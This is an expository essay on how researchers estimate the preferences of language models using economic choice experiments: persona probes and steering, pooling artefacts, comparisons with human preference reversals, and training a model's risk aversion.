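Their job-search experiment is harder to explain away. Each day, a model could accept a permanent wage or collect a benefit and wait for a better offer. The researchers used the lowest wage it accepted to estimate its discount factor, the weight it gave to the next day's income relative to today's. The average estimates were generally between 0.2 and 0.8. Even at 0.8, £100 due in a week would be worth only about £21 today, so these estimates are hard to believe as a description of patience.

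The estimated discount factors were also unstable. For the same model and story, they typically had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 as the wages and other details changed. Mistral Small 3.1's discount factor was 0.46 higher when the story concerned a job than when it concerned a financial asset. No discount factor fitted some sets of choices.

### The weights, a persona or one conversation

Some of this instability may come from pooling the choices of different choosers that researchers should analyse separately. The chooser could be the weights, a persona the weights produce, or a single conversation.

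Gilg and colleagues looked for preferences inside Gemma 3 27B. They trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates from the model's internal activity how much it prefers a task, using only the choices of the default Assistant. They then applied the probe to the "evil" persona, whose ranking of tasks had a correlation of −0.15 with the Assistant's. The probe's predictions had a correlation of +0.24 with the evil persona's ranking. If the probe had learned only what the Assistant likes, that correlation should have been about −0.15.

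Steering the model along the direction the probe had found also changed the choices of all six personas tested. On average, the chance of choosing a task rose from about 5 per cent with strong steering against the task to 95 per cent with strong steering towards it.

The personas therefore seem to share some of the machinery that marks a task as good, while disagreeing about which tasks are good. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of preferences common to all personas, which might be expected if, as some writers suggest, personas are masks worn by one underlying agent. Their evidence for shared machinery is limited. Steering had no comparable effect on the larger Qwen 3.5 122B, and a probe trained on its Assistant persona revealed almost nothing about a version trained to be sadistic.

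Treating the weights as the chooser makes sense for a developer who needs to know what a model might do under any instructions. But if personas can rank the same tasks in opposite ways, the weights as a whole may have no single ranking. A conversation provides one continuous record, but it seldom contains enough choices to estimate much. For Ana, the relevant chooser is the persona that her shopping agent's instructions produce, because that persona spends her money. Gilg and colleagues also suggest that personas are more likely than models to be welfare subjects, since a welfare subject seems to need broadly consistent preferences.

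Averaging over personas can produce a result that is true of none of them. Suppose one model books hotels as two personas, each with stable tastes. The thrifty persona values a room with a view at £10, and the lavish one values it at £50. Both have a price coefficient of −0.4 per pound. The table shows the percentage of bookings in which each pays for the view, the average for an equal mix of the two, and the logit model that best fits those averages.

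| Extra price | Thrifty persona | Lavish persona | Average | Fitted logit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 90 |
| £10 | 50 | 100 | 75 | 81 |
| £20 | 2 | 100 | 51 | 67 |
| £30 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| £40 | 0 | 98 | 49 | 33 |
| £50 | 0 | 50 | 25 | 19 |
| £60 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 10 |

The average across the two personas hardly changes between £20 and £40, so a researcher might think that the model ignores price in that range. The fitted model estimates willingness to pay at £30, but the thrifty persona almost never pays that price and the lavish one almost always does. Its price coefficient is about −0.07, less than a fifth the size of either persona's.

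Looking at each session separately would reveal the mixture, because at £30 the model would pay nearly every time in some sessions and hardly ever in others. Economists have the same problem when they pool data from shoppers with different tastes, and they have methods for estimating each group's tastes separately.

Pooling choices across personas can create a cycle even when each persona's preferences are transitive. For example, one persona might rank the drinks, from best to worst, as coffee, tea, chocolate; a second as tea, chocolate, coffee; and a third as chocolate, coffee, tea. Two of the three prefer coffee to tea, two prefer tea to chocolate, and two prefer chocolate to coffee. A cycle in a model's pooled choices therefore doesn't prove that any one persona is inconsistent.

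### Human preferences are partly made up on the spot

A defender of these measurements can reply that people are unstable in similar ways. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets. In one pair, the first bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, and the second gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Many people chose the first bet but put a higher price on the second. Economists suspected a flaw in the method, but David Grether and Charles Plott found the same effect in 1979 when they repeated the experiment with controls meant to remove it.

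In a study published in 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy various products for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with digits in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball. The researchers called this coherent arbitrariness, because the students' valuations made sense relative to one another even though an irrelevant number had set their level.

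Like these students, Buchanan and Foster's models rank options sensibly, but how strongly they prefer one to another depends partly on irrelevant details. That isn't enough to show that models have no preferences, because by the same standard people would have none either. Economists deal with the problem partly by limiting where they expect their estimates to hold. A forecast of coffee sales needs to hold only in cafés much like those that supplied the data. Similarly, an estimate of how a shopping agent weighs price against reviews can be useful as long as the agent keeps receiving similar prompts.

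This reply works well against the claim that models have no preferences at all. It gives less support to any particular measured value, because a keyboard can't be worth both $16 and $56 to a typical student.

### Keeping only the choices that survive

In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to deal with such conflicts. They separate the options on a menu from the frame, the features of the situation that affect a choice but should not affect a judgement of what is good for the chooser. Under their rule, coffee counts as better than tea for Ana only if she never chooses tea when coffee is available, in any frame.

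The resulting ranking can leave many pairs undecided, but it can't contain a cycle. When Ana picks a drink from a menu of all three, neither of the others can rank above it.

Models choose partly at random, so a test that requires a preference never to reverse is too strict for them. A researcher might instead require an option to win at least 90 per cent of the time in every frame. A preference for coffee over tea would pass if coffee won 97 per cent of runs when the prompt listed it first and 92 per cent when it was listed second. If tea beat hot chocolate in 95 per cent of runs in one order but 40 per cent in the other, the preference would fail, even though tea's average is well above half.

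In the investment experiment, discarding the choices that changed with order alone would keep all of them where one investment was plainly better, 86 per cent where return had to be weighed against risk, and 58 per cent where the investments were about equally good. Testing more frames would probably rule out more choices.

When we apply the rule to willingness to pay, we get a range. Reusens and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would pay HK$116 for a harbour view with the rooms in one order and HK$365 with them in the other. If we treat those estimates as the prices at which it switches, GPT-4o prefers the view below HK$116 and prefers to do without it above HK$365. Between the two, its choice depends on the order of the rooms, so we can't count it as a preference. An average of about HK$240 would be more convenient, but the range reflects the choices more accurately.

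The difficult part is deciding what counts as a frame. The order of a list is clearly a frame. News that the user's employer is paying gives the agent a good reason to spend more, so it isn't one. An "evil" persona is probably better treated as a different chooser, because if it were a frame, hardly any of the model's preferences about harmful tasks would count as stable. The currency trader story is a borderline case, and a researcher who calls it a frame will conclude that the models have no settled view about sharing money.

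Bernheim and Rangel also let the analyst discard choices made by someone who misunderstood the options. In the four-room experiment, this rule would exclude the periods when Sonnet 3.7 believed it had already answered every letter. But the analyst needs evidence of the misunderstanding and can't discard choices merely because they are inconvenient.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

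People's preferences stay somewhat stable whatever options they are offered, because they get hungry and tired every day and these needs lead them back to much the same things. A language model has no such needs, so any stability in its preferences must come from its training and its prompt.

Ana's budget also carries over from one choice to the next. If she overspends on Monday, she has less to spend on Friday, which gives her a reason to correct the mistake. A model that overspends in one session usually starts the next with a fresh budget.

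Memory also helps people stay consistent. A student who has just priced a keyboard can use that figure to price a trackball. Buchanan and Foster put every question to their models in a separate session, so the models could not look back at earlier answers to spot a contradiction. The scarcity of cycles is more impressive for this reason, because the consistency must have come from the models themselves. An agent with saved notes and a real account would be closer to Ana in both respects.

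The largest difference may be that a developer can change a model's preferences directly. Buchanan and Foster trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B towards different levels of risk aversion, with target β values of 0.0001 and 0.0045. They adjusted the weights until the gap between the scores for "A" and "B" matched the gap that the target utility implied. On investments outside the training data, the estimated values were 0.000087 and 0.00456. Each training run took less than three hours.

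Given a choice between a 5 per cent return with a standard deviation of 10 and a 9 per cent return with a standard deviation of 35, the first version would, on these estimates, pick the riskier investment about 98 per cent of the time and the second about 27 per cent. Both versions also chose much more evenly between identical investments than the original model did, so training can reduce some kinds of inconsistency as well as change preferences.

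Buchanan and Foster tested the new preferences only on investments, so the trained versions might behave differently when booking hotels. Still, no one can set a person's attitude to risk as precisely in an afternoon as training set these models'. If Ana has measured how her shopping agent handles risk or price, she will need to measure it again whenever the developer updates the model.
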